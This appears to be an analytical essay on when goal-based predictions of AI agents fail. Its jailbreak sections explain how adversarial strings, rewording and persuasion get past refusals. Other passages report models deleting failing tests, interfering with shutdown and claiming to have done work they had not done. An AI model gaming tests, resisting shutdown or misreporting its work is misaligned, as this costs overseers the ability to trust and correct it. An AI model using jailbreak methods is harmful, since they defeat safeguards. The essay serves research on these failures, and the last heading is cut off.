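# When AI Agents Do Not Act as Their Goals Predict, and What the Failures Show

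## What a goal-level prediction is and when it counts as failed

A goal-level prediction is a forecast of what a system will do, based on the goals and beliefs an observer attributes to it and the assumption that it acts sensibly on them. People routinely predict one another this way, and now they predict AI agents this way too. For example, a programmer who gives a coding agent a project with a failing test assumes the agent wants the tests to pass and predicts that it will fix the bug. The prediction is usually right, and the programmer can make it without knowing anything about neural networks.

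A goal-level prediction also takes very little work, because one sentence about the agent's goal replaces a detailed account of the model's computation. A language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and as a rule of thumb it performs two arithmetic operations per token for every weight it uses (weights are the numbers that training adjusts). A model that uses 30 billion weights therefore does about 60 billion operations per token, and more than a quadrillion over a bug fix of 20,000 tokens. The alternative to a goal-level prediction is a mechanism-level description, which covers weights, activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes to produce a token), tokens and training, and leaves out goals.

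Predicting what an AI agent will do from its goals takes little effort, but the prediction sometimes fails. A model may refuse a dangerous request and then grant it when it is reworded, make an error that no goal would explain, or interfere with its own shutdown. Training on one narrow task can change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks, and an agent with a known goal may act unexpectedly in an unfamiliar situation. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether AI systems have goals and beliefs at all, and these failures are part of the evidence.

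### What a language-model agent is

Developers build such an agent in stages. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a February post from the AI company Anthropic, describes the two that involve training. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the continuation of documents such as books, news articles, code and web forums. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, the network needs some version of long multiplication, and to continue a story it needs some model of what the characters want. In post-training, developers feed the network dialogues between a user and a speaker labelled the Assistant, and adjust the weights so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate and less harmful.

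The rest is ordinary software that runs the model and gives it tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web search. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format that it learns in post-training. The software carries out the request, appends the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or reaches its limit. The agent with the failing test reads the error message, opens a file, changes a line, runs the tests and reads the new result, generating more text at each step.

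The loop may have no part labeled "goal". The instruction to make the tests pass is in the text, and the tendency to follow it comes from training. Some agents have more of their goal written down. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a group of characters that ran on language models, including one whose initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. A reader of that description will expect the character to invite guests. That makes the character a natural candidate for having beliefs and desires under interpretationism, the view that to have them is to behave in ways that make sense in light of them.

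### Three ways of predicting one machine

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) develops this approach using the example of a chess computer whose opponent wants to predict its next move. The opponent could take the physical stance, which means determining the actual state of the circuits and applying the laws of nature to calculate the move. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. An opponent who knows the program could instead take the design stance, assuming that every part works as designed and following the program's instructions. In the intentional stance, the opponent treats the machine as having goals (checkmate, winning pieces), information about the board and good sense, and predicts that it will make the most rational move. This requires no knowledge of the circuits or the program.

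The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance, so only the intentional stance was usable. Dennett thought the calculation was the same whether one spoke of the computer's beliefs or its "information-store", and he kept this separate from the question of consciousness. We can therefore predict a coding agent by its goals without taking a position on whether it feels anything.

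A goal-level prediction is a prediction from the intentional stance. A mechanism-level description uses the physical stance and whatever parts of the design stance don't refer to goals. The design stance gives us less to work with for language models than it did for the chess computer, because nobody wrote the weights and no manual lists what each part is for. Developers know the training best, so a design-stance prediction about a language model tends to be that it will keep giving the kinds of answers that training rewarded.

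*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) illustrates how much work the intentional stance saves with an imagined contest between an Earthling and a Martian physicist of unlimited powers. Both overhear Mrs. Gardner on the telephone with someone she calls "dear", who will be home within the hour with the boss and should pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a bag. The Martian reaches the same prediction by computing every physical event, including the braking that averts a collision at a junction five miles away. The Earthling can make the prediction without knowing about the junction. Dennett added that a Martian who saw only particles would miss something real, because countless different finger movements all count as ordering 500 shares of General Motors and have the same effect on the market.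 "Real Patterns" (1991) develops this point.

Predicting from the intentional stance takes less effort but gives less detail. In chess, we can use it to rule out most legal moves as pointless, but half a dozen may remain, and we cannot use it to predict the exact words of a politician's speech. Likewise, the prediction "It will fix the bug" does not specify which line the agent will edit.

A more serious limitation is that anyone making these predictions must assume that the system is well designed and works as designed. Dennett wrote that people can predict a malfunction, such as a flooded computer failing to respond, only from the physical stance. Ten years later he compared malfunctioning systems to a half-melted amplifier, for which nobody can draw a wiring diagram. He held that when people seem to deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact of the matter about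 exactly what they believe.

Language models rarely fail through malfunction in this strict sense. A model can give an absurd answer even when every chip works and every multiplication is correct. In Dennett's terms, most of the interesting failures are weaknesses of design, and he did not think that one weakness obliges an observer to give up the intentional stance. He spoke of abandoning it in extreme cases, when a personality proves too unpredictable.

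### Whose goals the prediction is about

Unlike a chess computer, which plays one side of the board, a language model can portray any number of characters, so it is not entirely clear who "it" refers to in "it wants the tests to pass".

Marks and colleagues offer an answer, which they call the persona selection model and which they credit largely to earlier writers. Pre-training teaches a model to simulate a great many characters, or personas: real people, fictional ones, AIs from films. It also leaves the model with many hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training then refines this one character. Each training example pairs an input $x$ with a reply $y$ and works as evidence about the sort of character the Assistant is. If $h$ is one hypothesis about the Assistant, the change has roughly the shape of Bayes' rule:

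$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, h)\, P(h)$$

Weight shifts toward hypotheses on which the Assistant would have answered $x$ with $y$. It remains spread over multiple hypotheses, so chance and the text of the conversation affect which version of the Assistant appears in a given run. One predicts the system's behavior by asking what the Assistant would do.

Marks and colleagues use David, from a story that a pre-trained Claude model completed, as an example of a character. David's former colleague Linda needs his recommendation for a vice-president job that he secretly wants, so he writes her a lukewarm one. A reader can predict this from David's ambition without concluding that the model wants to be a vice-president. Marks and colleagues treat the Assistant as a character too. They think it is sensible to speak of the Assistant's beliefs and goals but risky to speak of the model's.

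They do not present this as a complete account. Models sometimes drop out of character, and some of their mistakes seem unlike any a person would make. It is also unclear whether the Assistant is the only source of goal-directed behaviour in the system. On one view, which its adherents often draw as a masked monster called a shoggoth, the model has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. On the opposite view, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a "router", a simple mechanism that picks which character speaks. In *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary for general readers, Anthropic also raises the worry that longer and more intensive post-training will make future systems less like characters.

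Marks and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer knowledgeably in general but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The training might produce an Alice who lies, or a switch that makes the model answer Olympic questions as Bob, who honestly doesn't know. The replies could be identical in both cases. But if an observer reasons that the model is hiding something and will therefore try to conceal it when questioned, that is a reasonable prediction for the lying Alice and a bad one for the switch.

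Marks and colleagues offer some evidence from a real model, though it does not settle much. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in the user's voice, in which a coin toss would decide between a dice problem (heads) and a script for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). The text stopped just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the set-up, the underlying pre-trained model typically put the odds near even. The Assistant's preferences showed even though the Assistant was not speaking. Perhaps the model itself has taken on those preferences, or perhaps the character's traits influence everything the model writes. A forecast of only what the Assistant will say does not cover this case.

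### When a forecast has failed

Failures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the method succeeds. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured this for beliefs. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some about how likely something was and others calling for a decision. From some of the answers they inferred a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and then tested whether $z$ predicted the rest.

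One number can encode any behaviour whatever if the rule linking the two is flexible enough, so they kept the rule rigid. For a yes-or-no decision $j$ they required

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where $a_j = 1$ means a yes and the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. In words, the stronger the belief, the likelier the model must be to act on it. For highly capable models the predictions put answers in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. Weaker models did much worse, and their decisions shifted more when the same choice appeared as a bet instead of a probability threshold.

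So attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its behavior, and it helps more with stronger models. But the experiment covers only single decisions. An agent that acts through tools for hours could well be harder to predict, and the result may not hold for goals.

A goal-level prediction has failed when someone derived a forecast from a stated goal, a clear observation contradicts the forecast, and the contradiction is more than bad luck on one sample. If the goal is to fix a bug, an agent that fixes it with ugly code hasn't contradicted the prediction. An agent that tries to fix the bug but can't has contradicted the prediction that it would succeed, but not the prediction that it would try. If the agent deletes the failing test instead, the prediction has clearly failed.

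Observations are often less clear than this, because it is hard to tell what a model believed about its situation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily alters a language model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An agent that misbehaves in a contrived test may therefore be playing a role in what it treats as fiction. If so, the observer may have identified the agent's goal correctly but misjudged what it believed about its situation.

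The condition about luck matters because models sample their tokens partly at random. Dennett predicted that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He allowed for a few who misheard, were being difficult or made a slip of the tongue, so one answer of thirty-four would not have refuted his prediction. Suppose the forecast for the coding agent is that it repairs the code in 95% of runs. If the forecast is right, each run has a 1 in 20 chance of going otherwise, but the chance of five or more such runs out of twenty independent ones is only about 1 in 400. That result would be strong evidence against the forecast.

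Smolin and Wilder give another reason to distrust a single run. For each of 30 cases per field, they had two models write several separate stretches of reasoning, then sampled several probability estimates from each stretch. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case was associated with which stretch of reasoning the model had written. They therefore distinguish the model from the instance, which is the model together with one particular text. Two instances of the same model can behave as if they held different beliefs about the same patient, so one odd run may be evidence about little more than that run. Rare behaviour can still matter a great deal for safety, but it is relevant to a stronger forecast, such as "it will never delete the tests", which one clear counterexample refutes.

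### Repairs

A repair is whatever we must add to a failed prediction to make it correct. For every failure, we should ask whether the repair still refers to goals and beliefs or only to mechanism.

According to Dennett, when a prediction about someone fails, people revise it in a fairly fixed order. They first suppose that the person did not hear, see or know something, or cared more about something than they had assumed. They doubt the person's rationality only later. If a creature draws a certain inference on some subjects but not on others, the observer needs a separate rule for each subject to predict what it will do. As the rules accumulate, the predictions become cumbersome, and eventually the observer has dropped the assumption of rationality and is working from the design stance.

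Three explanations could repair the forecast about the agent that deleted the failing test. "It believed the test was out of date" repairs it with a belief. "It wanted the tests to pass and did not care about the code" repairs it with a goal, and shows that the original forecast also assumed a second, unstated goal, working code. "Its training rewarded passing tests by any means" repairs it with a mechanism. The second and third explanations are compatible, since the training may be where the goal came from. A mechanical explanation is therefore not evidence against goals, because there always is one. What matters is whether the forecast comes out right without it. For Alice and Bob it does not, because nothing that either of them wants or believes explains the switch between them.

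Goal-level repairs have the opposite fault of being too easy to make. The psychologist B. F. Skinner suspected that talk of beliefs and desires could fit any data, and Dennett gave an example. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The lectern does stay put, but the prediction is worthless because the observer knew the outcome and chose the beliefs to fit it. A repair has to work on cases its inventor has not yet seen. If the agent deleted the test because it believed the test was out of date, it should leave the test alone when the instructions establish that the test is current. If it deletes the test anyway, the repair has failed too. Mechanism-level repairs must meet the same standard, since "something in the weights caused it" predicts nothing either.

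Do the failures show that a description of an AI system as an agent is only a shorter, approximate account of its mechanism, correct about most but not all of its behaviour? Or can a level of description have exceptions and still be autonomous, meaning that facts about goals and beliefs predict and explain one another without lower-level detail?

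## Jailbreaks: the same request refused in one form and granted in another

Developers train the Assistant to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as building a weapon. An observer might conclude that the Assistant does not want to help with harm, and predict that it will refuse a harmful request however the user words it, because the harm depends on what the user is asking for. The prediction applies to any request the model understands well enough to answer, though not to requests it cannot understand.

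Jailbreaks contradict this forecast. A model that refuses a request may grant it after changes that leave its meaning intact, and some models grant it when the user adds a meaningless string of characters. Chance doesn't fully explain this, because jailbreaks still worked when *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested GPT-4 and an early Claude with random sampling switched off. They worked even on requests that the developers had themselves used to test for safety.

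Some current models resist much better. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI security research, searched four leading models for universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole range of harmful requests. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack it ran, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both broke. Withstanding these attacks doesn't prove that a model can't be jailbroken. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as long as the other to break for biological misuse. According to the news site The Decoder, AISI later found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in only six hours.

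Safeguards outside the Assistant can also make a product more resistant to jailbreaks. *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2025) describes a test in which 86% of 10,000 machine-written attacks worked on an unprotected Claude. When Anthropic added a separate filter to screen questions and answers, 4.4% worked. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 likewise describes a stack of safeguards that should still prevent severe harm if an attacker gets past one of them. A forecast that the product won't help an attacker can therefore become more accurate even if the Assistant is just as willing to help as before.

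### Why refusal does not carry over

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and some inputs bring these aims into conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model can handle some inputs that it has not been trained to refuse. They argued that making models bigger would not fix either problem, because the conflict comes from the training objectives and a bigger model may gain abilities that safety training does not cover.

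The effect of competing objectives might be that the Assistant's goal of being helpful sometimes overrides its other goals. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, agrees that many jailbreaks exploit such conflicts, but he doubts that the model resolves them as an agent would. A person who has promised to be somewhere and comes across a chance to prevent a serious accident can weigh the two duties and break the promise. Millière argues that an ordinary language model does no such weighing, and that the outcome depends on which trained disposition the wording activates most strongly.

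If he is right, "it cared more about helping" describes what happened without predicting it. If the model really preferred helping, it should comply more readily when the help is worth more and the harm is smaller. If compliance changes with the phrasing while the help and harm stay the same, the observer can't predict it by knowing what the Assistant cares about.

Millière tested whether a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, would weigh conflicting norms. He used DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from 2025, which sometimes raised a safety concern in its written reasoning and then complied anyway. He concluded that better general reasoning does not by itself enable a model to settle conflicts between norms. That conclusion looks less secure for the best models of 2026, because two of them did well in FAR.AI's tests, although it is hard to know how much of their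 success was due to filters.

Mismatched generalisation suggests a repair to the explanation, which is to suppose that the Assistant did not realise the request was harmful. People miss harms too, but a person who understood the request well enough to answer it, as the model must, would normally see the harm. The observer therefore has to suppose that the model recognises harm in some forms of a request and misses it in others, depending on what the safety training happened to include. Millière gives a modest example of successful generalisation, in which a model trained to refuse to explain how to build a bomb will usually refuse for a missile as well. When the input is of an unfamiliar kind, developers end up patching one jailbreak after another. The result is a pile of separate rules, and an observer who relies on such a pile has, according to Dennett, stopped assuming rationality.

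A third explanation concerns the opening words of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer, and compared a safety-trained model with the pre-trained model it came from. At each position $k$ in the answer they measured how far apart the two models' predictions for the next token were:

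$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer before token $k$, and $D_k$ is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so safety training had mostly changed how replies begin.

They also ran the reverse experiment, starting the replies of pre-trained models that had no safety training with a few words of refusal. With the most effective opening, the share of harmful replies from Llama-2-7B fell from about 69% to 2%. In ordinary English, text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, so the model had already learned from pre-training how to continue. Little in safety training pushes a model to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example replies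 do not write ones that start to help with a crime and then refuse. And a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces other openings, so it is hardly ever penalised for what would follow them. A year later, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) described most safety training as still having this weakness.

Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn back to a refusal. The repair passed a test on new cases, making the model more robust against several known kinds of jailbreak. The explanation for the repair involves only mechanism, and it is hard to think of a goal or belief that could replace it, since someone who objects to poisoning people does not stop objecting because of the first three words of their own answer.

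### Whether the model still registers the harm

A false belief may explain why a model complies with a harmful request if the model failed to detect the harm. If it detected the harm and complied anyway, there must be another explanation. Researchers can look for this difference in the model's activations.

As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal depends on a particular direction in a model's activations. Removing it stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Later work found that many directions can have this effect, so a single direction does not fully explain refusal. That work also left open whether the 2024 direction represents "this is harmful" or just "refuse".

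Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, pulled the two apart in three small open models. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and again at the last formatting token before the reply. At the end of the request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. Just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. The researchers turned the earlier reading into a score:

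$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h_l, \mu_l^{\text{harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h_l, \mu_l^{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $h_l$ is the activation at layer $l$ of the model's $L$ layers, and each $\mu_l$ is the average activation for known harmful or harmless requests. A positive score means the request looks more like the harmful ones. A similar score, taken just before the reply, measures the model's tendency to refuse.

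Many harmful requests that the model granted still had positive harm scores. Meaningless strings and some other jailbreaks lowered the refusal score but sometimes left the harm score high. Persuasive rewording, by contrast, sometimes made the harm score negative, as if the model now classified the request as harmless. Training a model on up to 400 examples of compliance made it accept harmful requests but barely changed the harm score.

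A score like this might show only that the information is present somewhere in the model, so Zhao and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations changes what the model says. They added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, then shifted the activations. When they shifted a harmless request in the harmful direction, the model began to answer that the request could cause harm. Shifting it in the refusal direction generally did not have this effect. The harm signal therefore affects what the model says about harm when asked. It seems fair to call this knowledge in a limited sense, and in some jailbreaks the model has this knowledge but complies anyway.

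Zhao and colleagues also found the reverse mismatch, in which a model refused harmless requests that had low harm scores. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which presents its results as preliminary, reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a harmless question about detecting a bomb because of the question's form. The model had begun to refuse and then filled in a harmful request to fit, wrongly implying that the user wanted to make a bomb. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal features for refusing, it correctly described the question as being about bomb detection.

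Larger and newer experiments complicate the idea that a jailbroken model knows a request is harmful but complies anyway. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found separate harm and refusal signals in five model families. Some kinds of jailbreak suppress one signal before the reply begins, and others suppress both. The harm signal then returns at varying strength while the model writes the harmful reply, but too late to change the reply. Whether the model "knew" the request was harmful therefore depends partly on when the harm signal is measured.

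Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one such delay in Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a jailbreak got the model to start explaining how to make a bomb, features that promote grammar and consistency made it finish the sentence, even though it had already detected that it should refuse. It refused at the start of the next sentence. People also act against their better judgment, but we usually explain that by a stronger desire, and it is hard to see finishing a sentence as a stronger desire than avoiding helping with a bomb.

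### The drugged author

Meaningless strings are a particular problem for the persona selection model, which predicts a system's behavior from what the Assistant would do. Marks and colleagues admit this, and doubt that the language model takes the Assistant to be a character who complies when a request contains gibberish. They explain that the strings exploit "bugs" in the language model and corrupt its portrayal of the Assistant. The language model is still playing the Assistant, but badly, much as a character in a story might act strangely because someone has drugged the author. Once the reply has opened compliantly, the language model infers that the Assistant is complying and continues accordingly. Marks and colleagues treat arithmetic slips and self-contradiction similarly, as failures of execution rather than intention.

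As it stands, the analogy is too easy to apply. Any behaviour that does not fit the Assistant could count as the Assistant played badly, and the analogy would then be as impossible to refute as the claim that the lectern wants to stay put. To be useful, it has to help us predict behaviour.

If a meaningless string acts on the Assistant character like a drug, we might expect the character to return when the drug wears off. There is some evidence for this. Claude 3.5 Haiku went back to refusing at the first sentence break, although it had not been tricked by a meaningless string. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a more systematic test, in which researchers inserted the tokens that normally open the Assistant's turn at various points in a reply. The activations at those tokens separated harmful replies from harmless ones, and the separation was clearer the further the reply had gone. The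 model still seems to represent how the Assistant would judge the reply when those tokens mark the turn as the Assistant's.

On the other hand, drugs usually impair more than one thing, so a drunk author should also write muddled plots and clumsy sentences. Wei and colleagues noted that jailbroken models' answers often seemed informative and accurate, which is not what one expects from a drunk author. The drug would have to remove the character's scruples without affecting the prose or the chemistry. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest how that could happen, since a string can suppress the refusal signal without erasing the harm signal. But that explanation is about activations and no longer involves an author.

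If the string interferes with the model's portrayal of the Assistant, as the analogy suggests, compliance is poor evidence that the Assistant secretly wanted to help, and an observer has no reason to expect malice from it in the next conversation. But the prediction that the Assistant will refuse now holds only if nothing disrupts that portrayal, and we cannot tell from the Assistant's goals and beliefs which strings will disrupt it.

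On this view, a description of the model in terms of its goals holds only while the underlying mechanism works normally. The same is true of people, and nobody concludes from the existence of anaesthetics that patients have no goals. But a drug reaches a person through the bloodstream and an argument through the ears, so we can usually tell which is at work. A language model receives both arguments and inputs that disrupt its mechanism as tokens in the same conversation, which makes them harder to tell apart. How often the mechanism fails depends on the inputs, and someone trying to break the model will choose inputs that make it fail.

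### Lapses that have a goal-level account

Con artists also get people to act against their principles, and we can usually explain why in terms of the person's goals and beliefs. Millière describes a caller with plausible credentials who tells an employee that a system has failed, a deadline is close and the caller needs access to some files. The employee wants to help a colleague, believes the story and, under pressure, gives too little weight to the security rules. We can also tell from this explanation that more time, a chance to check the caller's identity, or training in how to recognise the trick would have prevented the lapse, because each changes what the employee believes or how carefully they weigh it.

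Persuasive jailbreaks come closest to this. When persuasion turns the harm score negative, both the model's internal state and its behaviour support the explanation that it came to believe the request was harmless. This explanation also predicts that the model will refuse once someone corrects the false impression. But Millière argues that gullibility can't be the whole explanation even here, because models that can recognise a story as implausible when asked about it may still comply with a request that depends on it.

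Some jailbreaks exploit a conflict between helping and avoiding harm. The model's goals explain its choice in these cases to the extent that the choice depends on the stakes, and they explain less of it the more it depends on phrasing. Other jailbreaks put a request in a form that safety training did not cover. One can say that the model failed to notice the harm, but only its training explains why it noticed the harm in one form and not in another.

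This explanation does not cover jailbreaks that use meaningless strings. The strings give the Assistant no reason to comply and no false belief about the request, and in some cases the model still represents the request as harmful. It is as if the employee had recognised the caller as a thief, had no wish to help him, and handed over the files because of a noise on the line.

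## Odd errors and habits that no goal explains

People usually find jailbreaks by looking for inputs that make a model behave unexpectedly, but language models also do strange things when nobody is trying to trip them up. A quirk is a stable or recurring oddity of behaviour that serves no goal an observer would attribute to the system, such as a wrong answer to a simple sum or overuse of a particular word. The Assistant's character explains some quirks, facts about tokens, weights or training rewards explain others, and a few need both kinds of explanation.

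### Calling 9.11 larger than 9.9

Many language models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, an error that a system able to do advanced mathematics and aiming to answer correctly should not make. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (August 2026) still lists this as a pervasive failure and attributes it to tokenisation, the way software cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. The number 9.11 is often split into "9", a point and "11", and 9.9 into "9", a point and "9". If the model compares the last pieces, it will pick 9.11 because 11 is larger than 9. It is not clear how many of the newest models still make the mistake.

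*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports tests in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, was asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 was bigger. The model was wrong every time in a question-and-answer format and right every time in a plainer format. (Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times, but with random sampling switched off, so the repeats add little.) It also compared 8.7 and 8.12 correctly in both formats. These results count against explaining the error by a belief that the numbers were software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.8. They also count against the simpler explanation that the model merely compared the last tokens. In either case, it should have got 8.7 and 8.12 wrong too.

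Sandoval traced the error to attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens. Each layer of this model has 32 attention heads working in parallel. Copying the tenth layer's attention from a successful run into a failing one corrected the answer every time, and copying in the other direction produced the error. Copying any eight of the sixteen even-numbered heads was enough, but copying seven never was, and copying from neighbouring layers did not work. The fix is narrow, since it failed on 10.9 and 10.11, but it can be tested without any claim about what the model wants or believes.

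### Denying and affirming 3 + 5 = 8

Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model from October 2025, contradicted itself when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. The expected answer was yes, and in its written reasoning the model checked the sum and found it correct. But its reply began with "No", called the equation incorrect, then correct, apologised, and ended by affirming it.

They attribute this to a strong bias toward answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic. Other researchers documented similar reversals in several assistants in 2025. Marks and colleagues guess that the language model portrays the Assistant as a character with conflicting traits, who is knowledgeable but says no to very easy questions, perhaps because they look like tricks. A simpler explanation is that "No" has become a likely first token after questions of this form. Assuring the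 model that there is no trick ought to help if it suspects one, but might do nothing if the bias is only toward a token.

A similar error appeared during the training of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card, the model worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 but wrote 48. It noticed, tried again, wrote 48 again, complained that it kept doing so by accident, and finally submitted 48. Anthropic found that training had mistakenly rewarded 48 as the answer, and that an internal feature promoting "48" was already active while the model was processing the question. Someone predicting from the model's goal would have expected 24, since the model had written down both the correct answer and its intention to give it.

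The fault also appeared in Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that it affected about 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, and did not expect it to occur at an appreciable rate in real use. It also affected variable names in code, so Anthropic now suspects that the cause is memorised sequences in general, not only wrongly marked answers.

While struggling with the triangle, Opus 4.6 also wrote that its fingers were possessed. A memorised answer explains the 48 but not the remark about fingers, which presumably draws on human writing.

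### Claiming to have a body

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Marks and colleagues recount that it also blamed errors on mishandling the laptop, such as failing to copy out a number by hand because the line had wrapped on the screen. A goal of accuracy should not lead a system that can identify itself as a program to claim that it owns a laptop.

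Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025. Its instructions called it a digital agent and told it that staff at Andon Labs, a partner company, could do physical work for a fee, so we would expect it to ask them to make any deliveries. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, on 31 March the agent invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon employee and claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the Simpsons, to sign a contract. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it could not wear clothes, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. After it noticed that it was April Fool's Day, it invented a meeting in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as a joke. It gave staff this explanation and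 went back to work.

The persona selection model explains such claims fairly well. Most of the characters in pre-training text are people, so a language model portraying the Assistant may portray it as a person. In a mild case, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, and it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". We can account for the claims by supposing that the Assistant sometimes believes it is human. In new cases, we would then expect it to invent meetings, clothes and journeys, but not to claim to be an inanimate object. We still cannot predict when the Assistant will act on this belief. The shop agent had been told what it was, and Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode.

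o3 may instead have made up the laptop to hide that it had not done the work. Halstead and Westover found that the written reasoning of o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, sometimes showed it knowingly claiming to have done work that it had not done. If o3 was doing the same, the forecast left out one of its goals, which was to appear to have finished the job. A model should make up cover stories mainly when it has a failure to hide, but a mistaken self-image should also lead to false claims when nothing is at stake. The remarks about sugar seem to come from a mistaken self-image, while either explanation could account for the laptop.

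Newer models ran the shop better. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), which covers Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, does not mention the agent claiming to be human again. It does describe a new oddity, in which the shop agent and the AI agent acting as its chief executive sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". It is less clear whether OpenAI's 2026 models still claim to own computers.

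A trait of the character can also show up in the model's internal activity. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) identified patterns of activity in two small open models that correspond to character traits, including a tendency to make things up. When the researchers strengthened that pattern, the models began inventing information. "It tends to make things up" and "this pattern is active" can therefore be two descriptions of the same fact. The decimal error is different because nobody has found a description of the character that would predict it.

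### Goblins

OpenAI traced one verbal habit in unusual detail in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The models were putting these creatures into metaphors. One might predict an occasional lively metaphor from the goal of writing clear and pleasant answers, but hardly the same creature again and again.

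By GPT-5.4 the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as the rest. According to OpenAI figures reported by Northeastern Global News (2026), mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% for Nerdy, 737% for Quirky and 453% for Cynical, and hardly changed for Professional and Efficient. So far the character explains the pattern quite well, since a playful character might well talk about goblins and a businesslike one would not.

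It does not explain why the models settled on goblins instead of, for example, puns. To find out, OpenAI compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the words became more common by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI thinks further training on the models' own outputs helped the habit spread. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but still used the words more than GPT-5.4. Its training examples contained many goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics.

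OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before these changes, so OpenAI instructed its coding agent not to mention goblins. If the explanation is right, models that never trained on that reward or on data it influenced should not have the habit, even without such an instruction. Most verbal habits are not explained this well. Claude Mythos Preview often uses "wedge" and "belt and suspenders", and Anthropic does not say why.

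### Three readings of a mistake

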